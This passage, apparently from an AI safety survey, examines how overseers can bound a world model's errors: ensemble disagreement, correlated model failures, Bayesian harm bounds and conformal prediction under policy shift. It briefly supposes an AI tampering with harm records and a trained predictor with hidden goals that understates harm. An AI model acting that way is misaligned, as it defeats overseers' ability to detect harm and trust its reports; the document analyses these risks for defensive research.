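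Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case, and separately trained networks have less in common. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) split the avoidable error of an average member into a visible part, which pooling the members' predictions removes, and an invisible part, which remains. Their fits for publicly available models imply that making the models ten times larger cuts the visible part by 24% to 37% and the invisible part by 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the avoidable error as models grow. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error no model could avoid. It is also an average over ordinary text, so we can infer little from it about rare cases.

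Ensembles designed to save compute lose much of this benefit. Members that shared the first half of their training lost about 63% of the spread that fully separate training would have produced, according to Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' formula. Rewarding the members for disagreeing increased the spread, but mostly by making each member worse.

### A re-test of the Robotic World Model

The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter, who developed it, later added an ensemble of five predictors and subtracted the predictors' disagreement from the reward, as in MOPO. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (November 2026), Singh tested whether that disagreement matched the real errors. The test used the released model and ten recorded 20-second episodes, which provide 20 separate stretches of 400 steps.

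Disagreement within the ensemble was a good guide to which errors were larger. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, its rank correlation with error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Errors tend to grow as a simulation goes on, so the step count would also rank them fairly well, but disagreement ranked them better.

The disagreement was far too small compared with the error. An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the prediction should contain about 68% of outcomes, but at 100 steps the ensemble's intervals contained 4.6%. Even one step ahead, the disagreement was 8.3 times smaller than the error.

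One reason is that each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with all the others. A large shared trunk summarises the robot's recent history, and five small heads turn that summary into predictions. If the trunk loses or distorts information, it affects all five heads and can't be detected from the spread of their predictions.

Another reason the spread understates the error is how the released code simulates several steps. After each step, it averages the five members' predictions and gives every member that average as its next input. Differences between the members therefore don't accumulate, so at step 100 the spread still reflects one step of disagreement, while the error has built up over 100 steps. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

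Giving each member its own trunk helped only modestly. Singh trained new models and tested them on held-out episodes, with each member again continuing from its own predictions. At 100 steps, ensembles with a shared trunk covered 42% of outcomes, and ensembles of three separate networks covered 48%. Ensembles of five separate networks reached 60%, but were tested on only four stretches of data.

Singh also tried to correct the spread by multiplying it. The necessary factor was 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so a single constant like the penalty's λ could not correct it at every horizon. A separate factor for each horizon, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth (a relative of conformal prediction), brought coverage of the released model's one-standard-deviation intervals back to about 68%. The two-standard-deviation intervals should contain 95% of outcomes but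 still contained only 84% at 100 steps, because a normal distribution underestimates how often very large errors occur, and those errors matter most for safety. For the newly trained models on unseen episodes, pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks showed calibration.

These results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and one small dataset. Singh didn't train a policy, so nobody knows how much the undersized penalty would harm a policy's performance in practice. The release doesn't record its training data. If the ten episodes were part of it, the figures at 100 steps may be too favourable, because Singh's own models looked better calibrated at that horizon on episodes they were trained on. The developers never presented the disagreement as a calibrated interval. But the disagreement didn't track the size of the error, which a guarantee based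 on the penalty would require.

### Systems built separately still fail together

Perhaps separate teams could avoid shared errors by building their models without contact. The safety argument for running several versions of a program depends on the same idea, which *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested directly. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss it. After an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

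Based on the reported test statistic, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Programs from the two universities failed on the same inputs. Students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the geometry, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

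AI programmers also make correlated errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents that were built on models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of them contained the same mistake, which was to use the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing those points.

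Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions, because taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from a single program with 10,469 failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting protects very well against one bad program, but it can't help when two of the three make the same mistake. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

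*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which weakens the case for relying on better models to check each other.

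More recent measurements agree:

- Forecasting is the closest of these tasks to what a world model does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that level, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, so six judges counted as about two. Pairs of a leading model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, but adding such judges didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.
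- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Pairwise correlations between models' errors can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio between the two figures is uncertain. But Chen also proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, which is the number an overseer would need.

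Some shared "errors" could be mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this and flagged 5.5% of their questions. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

### How weather forecasters correct their ensembles

Weather ensembles have the same weakness, as ECMWF's overconfident temperature forecasts showed. Forecasters can correct for it without knowing how much error the members share, because they compare the spread with the observed weather day after day and widen it accordingly.

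According to *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026), when the members predict probabilities, the spread is correct if it equals their average squared distance from the real frequency among cases where the ensemble gives the same set of predictions. Checking this requires observed outcomes, as did rescaling the spread in the robot re-test. Simulating the members separately required no outcomes, but it left the intervals far too narrow. Developers of a safety world model could rescale the spread in the same way for routine actions, but they would have to assume that the correction also holds for rare and dangerous ones. Even for a single walking robot, predicting further ahead was enough to make the correction grow sixfold. Weighting the members by how well they fit the data, as Bayesian methods do, doesn't solve this problem if all of them omit the same mechanism.

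Disagreement is more reliable for ranking predictions by error than for estimating the size of the error, but the ranking can fail too. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions like those a trained policy would take, and 0.027 for random actions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a worse failure in the type of world model used by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. When a simulation began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first and then dropped to its normal level, while the simulated robot's position kept drifting away from the real robot's. The simulations seemed to return to familiar states whether or not the real robot would have. They also predicted rewards that were too high.

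A penalty on disagreement can make errors that all the models share harder to notice, because it steers the AI towards actions on which the models agree, including any on which they are all wrong.

Disagreement is still a good way to choose which actions to review. If overseers can review 100 of 10,000 proposed actions, starting with the most disputed ones should find errors faster than choosing at random, as long as someone has checked the ranking on similar actions. But low disagreement on the remaining 9,900 doesn't put an upper limit on the model gap. Trying a random sample of them and grading the predictions would provide a limit, though only for actions that people are willing to try.

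## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

A Bayesian method starts with a very large collection of world models, whereas an ensemble usually has a handful and weights them equally. The method gives each model a weight and shifts weight towards the models that predict the data best. An overseer can then adopt the rule of allowing an action only if harm is improbable under every model that remains plausible. If the true model is one of these, this rule limits the real probability of harm, even though nobody knows which model is true.

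A model's prior is its weight before the data arrive, and its posterior is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior by the probability the model assigned to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two models start at 50% each and one assigned the data 49 times as much probability as the other, their weights become 98% and 2%.

### Averaged risk and the cautious rule

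Suppose the 2% model predicts that a proposed action will certainly cause harm, and the 98% model predicts no harm. The averaged risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0, or 2%, so a checker with a 5% limit would allow the action, even though it will certainly cause harm if the 2% model is true. The cautious rule uses the highest risk that any plausible model predicts, which is 100%, so it blocks the action.

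However, the cautious checker can block many harmless actions. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, and each has its own model with 2% weight that predicts certain harm, while the other models predict none. If the weights are right, about 20 of the actions are harmful. The averaging checker allows all 1,000, while the cautious checker blocks them all, including about 980 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if each harm would be a catastrophe, but not if it would be as minor as a misaddressed email.

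The result also depends on the cut-off for "plausible". The 2% model can block the action if the cut-off is 1%, but a cut-off of 5% excludes it. The estimated risk is then zero, which is lower than the average, even though the rule is meant to be cautious.

### Two theorems

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions under which the cautious rule gives a guarantee. It assumes that the data were generated by one model on a possibly infinite list, and that this model has a prior above zero. Each model on the list gives a probability of harm for any action in any situation.

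Their first theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that no two models are equivalent. The true model's weight then tends towards 1, so after some number of observations N it permanently exceeds every other model's weight. The checker multiplies each model's weight by its predicted probability of harm and picks the model with the largest product. After N observations, the chosen model's predicted probability of harm is never lower than the real one, because every other model has less weight than the true model and can match its product only by predicting a higher probability of harm.

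In the two-model example, the products are 0.02 and 0, so the checker picks the 2% model and blocks the action. It would do the same if that model's weight were one in a billion, because the other model predicts no harm.

The theorem proves that N exists but doesn't give its size, so a checker can't tell whether it has reached N. Before N, the chosen model may understate the danger. In practice, the result therefore offers only reassurance, unless further assumptions about the models make it possible to work out how fast the weights converge.

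Observations also stop being independent once an AI's actions affect what it sees next. The second theorem allows for this. The true model may then never dominate, but if its prior is *w*, then with probability at least 1 − *f* its weight never falls below *fw*. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by the true model's weight. This price never rises on average, so no one can expect to profit from buying the stock and selling it later. But if the price had more than an *f* chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/*f*, someone could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling when it did.

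The checker therefore ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If α is less than *fw*, then with probability at least 1 − *f* the true model is always among those kept. The highest risk predicted by any kept model is then an upper bound on the real risk of every action, at all times from the start.

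A weaker version of the bound requires no ranking. It divides the largest product of weight and predicted harm by *fw*. In the two-model example, if *f* is 5% and the true model's prior weight is 50%, the bound is 0.02/0.025, or 80%. If the prior weight is 1%, the bound is 4,000%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Nobody knows *w*, because nobody knows which model is true, and *w* may be tiny. One common kind of prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. A model that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, then starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. Another model could be a copy of the true one with an added clause saying that some untried action causes a disaster. If the clause adds 20 bits, the copy has about a millionth of the true model's weight, and that ratio stays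 the same until someone tries the action. Once the true model has gained substantial weight, the copy's weight is far above α, so the checker blocks the action. Someone could write such a clause for almost any new action, so a checker with α low enough for the guarantee to hold would block nearly everything new. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

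### The exploding bandit

To test the rules, Bengio and colleagues used a game small enough for exact calculation. A gambling machine has ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features. Pulling an arm earns one point for each of its features that is on a hidden list, plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a world model with the same prior. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous. An agent that favours high expected rewards plays up to 25 rounds, while a checker blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a set limit.

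Over 10,000 games, the second theorem's rule with a very small α blocked almost every arm, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. With intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as averaging the risk. The first theorem's rule, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as restrictive as the second theorem's rule with a small α. Even a checker that knew the hidden list allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per round, since 25 rounds at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one.

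A 95% guarantee in this game requires an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. In a separate test without blocking, the estimated risk was at least as high as the real risk more often than the theorem guarantees. The less dangerous arms account for this good overall rate. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

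The conditions were also unusually favorable to averaging. The game drew each hidden list from the same prior the checker used, which makes averaged risks correct on average. The true list was always among the 1,024, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the true model is missing.

### When the true model is missing

The premise that the true model has a prior above zero is called realizability. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it fails. A coin is fair, but the only two models say that it lands heads 90% of the time and 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the first model by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 100 tosses, heads or tails is typically ahead by about ten, which gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one in favour of a wrong model. The lead keeps reversing, and the near-certainty switches to the other wrong model each time.

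Anyone who counted the tosses would notice this failure, since 55 heads in 100 is far from 90. A missing hazard can be much harder to detect. Suppose a valve fails above a pressure that no operator has ever used. Model A includes this failure and model B omits it. They make identical predictions at ordinary pressures, so every reading there multiplies both weights by the same factor. If A started at 1%, it still has 1% after a million readings, and a cautious checker can take it into account. But if nobody thought of A, its weight starts at zero, and no multiplication can raise it. B then passes every calibration check at ordinary pressures, and the checker reports no risk from raising the pressure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that experiments provide little information when every hypothesis predicts them equally well. Only a trial at high pressure could distinguish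 A from B, and the world model was meant to avoid such trials.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with recording harm. One model predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when someone records it. Their predictions agree as long as the recording works. If the recording fails, perhaps because an AI tampered with it, the data fit the second model better and the update wrongly favours it. A checker that keeps both models could still treat tampering as harmful and try to prevent the first instance.

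By the earlier inequality, a nearly correct model can stand in for the true one if the overseer adds the model gap to its predicted risk. But it must also keep enough weight as the overseer updates on new data. Suppose it includes the valve's failure, and a rival omits the failure but gives each ordinary reading 0.1% more probability. After 10,000 ordinary readings, the rival's weight relative to the nearly correct model has grown by a factor of about 22,000. With independent data and no true model on the list, the weight goes to the models that best match the data collected, even if they are wrong about the events that matter.

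*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defends realizability by allowing a very broad class of models. These can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This breadth makes it plausible that the class includes a correct model, but it doesn't give that model much weight, because the prior falls exponentially with description length. The harm bound is therefore guaranteed only under a premise that ordinary data can't confirm.

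### Scientist AI and approximate posteriors

Nobody can calculate exact weights for every possible model of an open environment. LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation, is developing Scientist AI, in which a neural network would learn to approximate these weights. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives a non-technical overview of the system, and the paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues presents its formal safety case.

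The network, called the Predictor, estimates how probable a statement is given all the training data. Those data distinguish "someone claimed X" from a direct measurement of X, so the Predictor learns what is true instead of what people tend to say. For harder questions, a second component proposes hidden facts that might explain the evidence, and the Predictor averages over them. A guardrail then withholds any output whose predicted harm is too high.

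Approximation is riskier for the cautious rule than for averaging. Overlooking a model with a weight of 2% changes the average by at most two percentage points, but it can change the highest predicted risk from 100% to zero. If a system draws 100 models at random according to their weights, it has a 13% chance of missing that model. With five draws, the size of a typical ensemble, the chance is 90%. For a 95% chance of finding a model with a weight of 0.05%, the system needs about 6,000 draws, though a better search might need fewer.

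The safety case mostly addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that has hidden goals and understates harm in a coordinated way. Its main theorem bounds the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar training losses. The second is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

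The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It measures safety relative to the ideal posterior and doesn't establish whether that posterior recognises the relevant hazards. The arguments for accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and they assume that the mechanisms behind future events were already at work in the past. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it makes the Predictor more trustworthy but doesn't bound the model gap.

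Today's language models aren't trained this way, but some already give fairly consistent probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probabilities of its possible hidden causes and of the event given each cause. The second set of answers implies a probability for the event, which should match the direct answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so the check can flag doubtful answers even when the outcome is unknown. But consistency is much easier than accuracy. Measured in log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency. Potash also kept the correct probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the test provides no evidence about rare harms.

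Better predictions may not make an AI agent proportionally safer, either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on a world model's predictions didn't steadily improve safety. Using these predictions to constrain actions sometimes helped, but the agent could complete fewer tasks and cost much more to run.

### Sets of probabilities

Another response to the realizability problem is to stop requiring exact probabilities. In the simplest version, the overseer uses a range of priors. Suppose the prior probability of the harmful model in the two-model example could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. After evidence of 49 to 1 against that model, its posterior probability lies between about 0.2% and 16%, and a cautious checker uses 16%. This protects against a badly chosen prior, but it cannot add a model that every prior leaves out.

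Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, goes further by letting a single hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The truth only has to lie in a set with some prior weight. For the valve, one hypothesis could say that readings follow a known law at the pressures tested so far, and that anything may happen above them. That hypothesis is true even if nobody has thought of the valve failing. But the agent judges each action by the worst case in the set, so it would never raise the pressure, whether or not the valve is weak. The hypothesis also has to be vague about the right thing. Allowing for anything at high pressure doesn't help if the valve can fail from corrosion at ordinary pressure.

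Sets of probabilities are also harder to grade. Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes them for Scientist AI because a published prediction can change the outcome. If announcing a 10% chance of success makes 10% correct, and announcing 90% makes 90% correct, a fixed rule for reporting a set keeps the system from choosing between them. Heitzig notes that it is hard to elicit honest sets with a proper score. A forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, so it would be harder for a system that reports sets to earn a track record, even on routine questions with known outcomes.

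## Conformal prediction before and after a change of conditions

A forecaster can avoid ever being wrong by giving a wide enough range. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, limits how often the outcome falls outside the range while keeping the range about as narrow as the model's past errors allow. It works even with a bad model and, unlike the Bayesian bounds, doesn't require the true model to be on a list of candidates. But it does require past predictions with known outcomes and a reason to think the next case is like them.

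### From past errors to a predicted set

Suppose a world model predicts where a box will end up after a robot pushes it. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, has four steps:

1. Train the model on some recorded pushes, then stop changing it.
2. Run the model on *n* other pushes, the calibration set, and score each by its error, the distance between the predicted and the real position.
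3. Choose a miss rate α and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new push, predict that the box will end up within *q* of the position the model gives.

With 99 calibration pushes and a miss rate of 10%, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 4 centimetres, the predicted set for every new push is a circle of radius 4 centimetres.

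The coverage theorem guarantees that the real outcome falls inside the set with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof based on ranks. If the new push is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The outcome falls inside the set exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90%. Ties between errors can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(*n* + 1).

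The proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate. A terrible model has large errors, so its prediction sets are large and probably useless, but they still contain the outcome as often as promised. The score doesn't have to be the plain error. For example, dividing each error by the spread of an ensemble's predictions gives wider sets where the members disagree more. This method uses the spread to rank cases by their likely error, which the spread often does well. It uses real outcomes to set the scale, which the spread got badly wrong for the walking robot.

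The calibration cases have to be new to the model, because a model's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new cases. Choosing between models on the calibration set can also invalidate the guarantee. If engineers keep whichever of two models has smaller errors on that set, those errors may be small partly by chance.

Even when the premise holds, the 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, calculate how much coverage varies between sets when the cases are independent. The standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 cases and about 0.3 with 9,999. With 99 cases, an overseer who wants 95% confidence that their particular set will give at least 90% coverage can use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

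### Averages over cases

Suppose 90% of an AI's proposed actions are routine and 10% are dangerous. Prediction sets that always contain the true outcome for routine actions and never contain it for dangerous ones have 90% coverage, so they satisfy the theorem. An overseer would prefer 90% coverage for each individual action, but no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Lei and Wasserman, and later Barber and colleagues, proved versions of this result. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for inputs that vary continuously. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α at every input for every possible distribution, then for any given input it must return an infinitely wide interval with probability at least 1 − α.

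The proof uses a distribution in which one very rare input has a completely different outcome from its neighbours. The calibration set will almost certainly not contain that input, so it looks the same whether or not the exception exists. A method that has to be right in both situations must always allow for the exception. A Bayesian checker faces the same problem with a model in which some untried action causes a disaster, but it can at least give that model a low prior weight, which conformal prediction can't do because it has no prior.

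The overseer can get coverage for each of a few broad groups by sorting the calibration cases into those groups, such as gentle and hard pushes, and finding a separate *q* for each. Every group then needs its own outcomes. For a group that has none, the method returns the set of all possible outcomes, which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide whether to allow an action.

The averaging also affects a checker that approves an action only if the predicted set contains no harmful outcome. An approved action can cause harm only if the outcome falls outside its set, so at most a share α of all proposed actions are both approved and harmful. The harmful share of *approved* actions can be much larger. If α is 10% and the checker approves a fifth of the proposals, up to half of the approved actions could be harmful without violating the guarantee.

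### Rare harms and long runs

With too few calibration cases, the error that step 3 specifies doesn't exist. For a 1% miss rate and 50 cases, *q* would be the 51st smallest of 50 errors, so the prediction has to include every possible outcome. Avoiding this requires at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is nine for a miss rate of 10%, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. With exactly this minimum, *q* is the largest error in the calibration set. For 95% confidence that the miss rate holds for one particular calibration set, the requirement roughly triples, as the 3/N rule implies.

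Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the amount of testing that rare harms require. It helps mainly with miss rates of around 1% or 10%, where it turns a modest number of real outcomes into a guarantee about many more predictions of the same kind.

A world model usually has to predict many steps ahead, and coverage at each step doesn't guarantee coverage of the whole run. If the sets have 99% coverage at each of 100 steps, the theorem still allows every run to contain a miss, because the misses at different steps could all fall in different runs. One solution is to divide the acceptable chance of a miss among the steps. To keep the chance of any miss in 1,000 steps to at most 10%, the chance at each step can be no more than 0.01%, and calibrating at that level takes at least 9,999 recorded runs.

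Scoring whole runs takes much less data. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) plan a robot's movements among other moving agents. They score each run by its largest error over all times, prediction horizons and agents, after dividing each error by a constant for its typical size. With one score per run, nine runs are enough for a 10% miss rate over the whole run. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. However, the prediction sets have to allow for the worst moment of a run, so they tend to be wide.

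*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) uses the same idea to decide when a program searching for the best solution to a problem can stop. The program may check hundreds of times whether its current solution is good enough, and any of those checks could stop it too early. Calibrating one stopping threshold on complete runs cut computing time by more than 60%, while guaranteeing with 95% probability that the solution was within 0.1% of the best.

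Scoring each run as a whole also leaves some world models with little calibration data. The re-test of the walking robot used ten recorded episodes, which contain thousands of steps but give only ten scores. Ten scores can't guarantee a miss rate below one in eleven (about 9%).

### Weighting errors for a new policy

The coverage theorem no longer applies if the new cases come from a different distribution. A change of policy can cause this even when the model and the world stay the same. Suppose the calibration set contains 90 gentle pushes and 10 hard ones, and the model's errors are larger for every hard push than for any gentle one. A 90% prediction set is then wide enough for all the gentle pushes and almost none of the hard ones. If a new policy uses hard pushes half the time, coverage falls to a little over 50%.

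Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this by weighting each calibration error by the likelihood ratio, which is how common its input is under the new conditions divided by how common it was under the old ones. Hard pushes went from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5, while each gentle push gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The new case also gets a weight, and its error is treated as infinite because it is still unknown. The method then adds up the weights in order from the smallest error to the largest and takes the first error at which the total reaches 90% of the sum of all the weights. Here that is the ninth smallest of the ten errors for hard pushes, and coverage is back above 90%.

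Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which a common formula estimates as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For these 100 pushes it is 36. The weighted method also fails sooner as the miss rate is lowered. At a miss rate of 1%, 100 unweighted outcomes are just enough for a finite set. With the weights, a new hard push carries almost 5% of the total weight, so the 99% point is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome.

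Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA wing sections, each described by five features. They repeatedly calibrated 90% prediction sets on part of the data, then resampled the rest so that certain feature values became more common. Ordinary conformal sets covered 82.2% of the resampled cases on average. Weights based on the true likelihood ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%, and weights learned from data raised it to 91.0%.

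Engineers can learn the weights without outcome data by training a classifier to distinguish inputs under the old conditions from inputs under the new ones, then converting its odds into weights. This is useful for a safety model because an AI can list the actions it would take in a recorded situation without taking them. The weights are harder to learn after the first step, because the likelihood ratio then depends on which states the new policy reaches as well as which actions it chooses there. Finding out which states it reaches requires either running the policy or trusting the world model to simulate it.

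The weighting depends on three assumptions. First, the relation between inputs and outcomes must be unchanged, so that a hard push still moves the box as it used to. Second, the likelihood ratio must be known or well estimated, which is difficult for complicated inputs such as camera images. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of estimating such quantities has held back the practical use of conformal prediction under distribution shift. Third, every kind of input that occurs under the new policy must have been possible under the old one. If the old policy never pushed hard, the ratio for hard pushes is infinite, and reweighting the gentle pushes cannot make up for the missing data.

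The new distribution must also not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes an ordinary shift in inputs, which is fixed in advance, from a feedback shift, in which earlier data influence the new inputs. An AI creates a feedback shift when it plans with a model that is then updated on the results. Weighted methods exist for this case too, but using them requires knowing how the new inputs depend on the old data.

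Searching for good actions can make the weights very uneven. Suppose an AI draws 1,000 candidate actions at random and takes the one with the best predicted result. The highest-ranked actions are then up to 1,000 times as likely to be taken as they would be if the AI chose at random. Even if an overseer knows exactly how the AI ranks actions, 10,000 outcomes from randomly chosen actions have an effective sample size of only about 20, which is enough for a miss rate of about 5%. Without the weights, the calibration set would mostly consist of actions that the AI would never take, with very few of those that look best because the model is wrong about them.

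### A fixed robot model under a changed policy

In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested the weighting on a released world model for a Franka robot arm. The model predicts a numerical description of the next camera frame from two frames and the arm's movements. They kept the model fixed and scored it on 192 recorded one-step transitions from 15 episodes in which the arm picked up, pushed and folded things. Larger movements tended to have larger prediction errors (rank correlation 0.82).

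Mittal and Gupta then simulated a change of policy by reweighting these 192 transitions. Under the old policy small movements were more common, and under the new one large movements were. At the strongest setting, the new policy made some transitions 20 times as likely as before and others a twentieth as likely. In each of 50 repetitions, they drew 500 transitions under the old policy for calibration and 10,000 under the new one for testing. The table shows the results for 90% sets:

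| Shift | Coverage without weights | Coverage with learned weights | Coverage with learned weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size with learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The model's accuracy on a given transition was the same in every row. Under the strong shift, the ordinary sets still missed 45% of outcomes because they were calibrated on the wrong mixture of movements. The learned weights corrected this by making the sets about 36% wider.

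Capping the weights, or clipping them, is a common way to stop a few cases from dominating the result. Under the strong shift, clipping raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights are correct for a milder change of policy than the one that took place. The larger effective sample size therefore did not mean that calibration had improved.

The experiment shows that calibration for one policy needn't hold for another, but it was an easy test of the correction. The robot never ran under a new policy. Calibration and testing drew on the same 192 transitions, so the behavior of the arm and the objects couldn't change, and every movement in the test was also possible during calibration. The classifier received the one feature that determined the shift, and its form matched the true likelihood ratio. A real change of policy might alter many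 features at once, and the engineers wouldn't know in advance which ones matter.

Mittal and Gupta also proved a limit on how much coverage can fall because of errors in the weights. Imperfect weights are exactly right for some other distribution, and coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between that distribution and the intended one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Under the strong shift, it was 0.9% for the learned weights, which guarantees coverage of 89.1%. But calculating the distance required the true likelihood ratio, which engineers wouldn't have in a real deployment. A second bound uses only the classifier's performance. It guaranteed just 66.5%, even though Mittal and Gupta could calculate that performance exactly over the 192 transitions.

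The guarantee covers only one step. The likelihood ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios for its actions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the 20 actions in a run, the run's weight is about a million.

### Making room for a shift of limited size

Engineers who can't estimate the likelihood ratio may still be willing to assume the shift is small. If the total variation distance between the old and new conditions is at most ε, coverage falls by at most ε. To keep 90% coverage with an ε of 5%, they can calibrate for 95%. *C-GRPO* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems. The model's coverage on other question sets, including difficult science questions, stayed above the bound.

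The bound can be very cautious. In the robot experiment, the strong shift had a distance of 63.7%, so the bound guaranteed coverage of only about 26%, while the ordinary sets achieved 55%. This caution is unavoidable if we know only the distance, since every new case could be a miss. When ε is as large as the acceptable miss rate, only the set of all outcomes guarantees that rate. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million with any smaller set therefore requires knowing that the conditions have shifted by less than one in a million.

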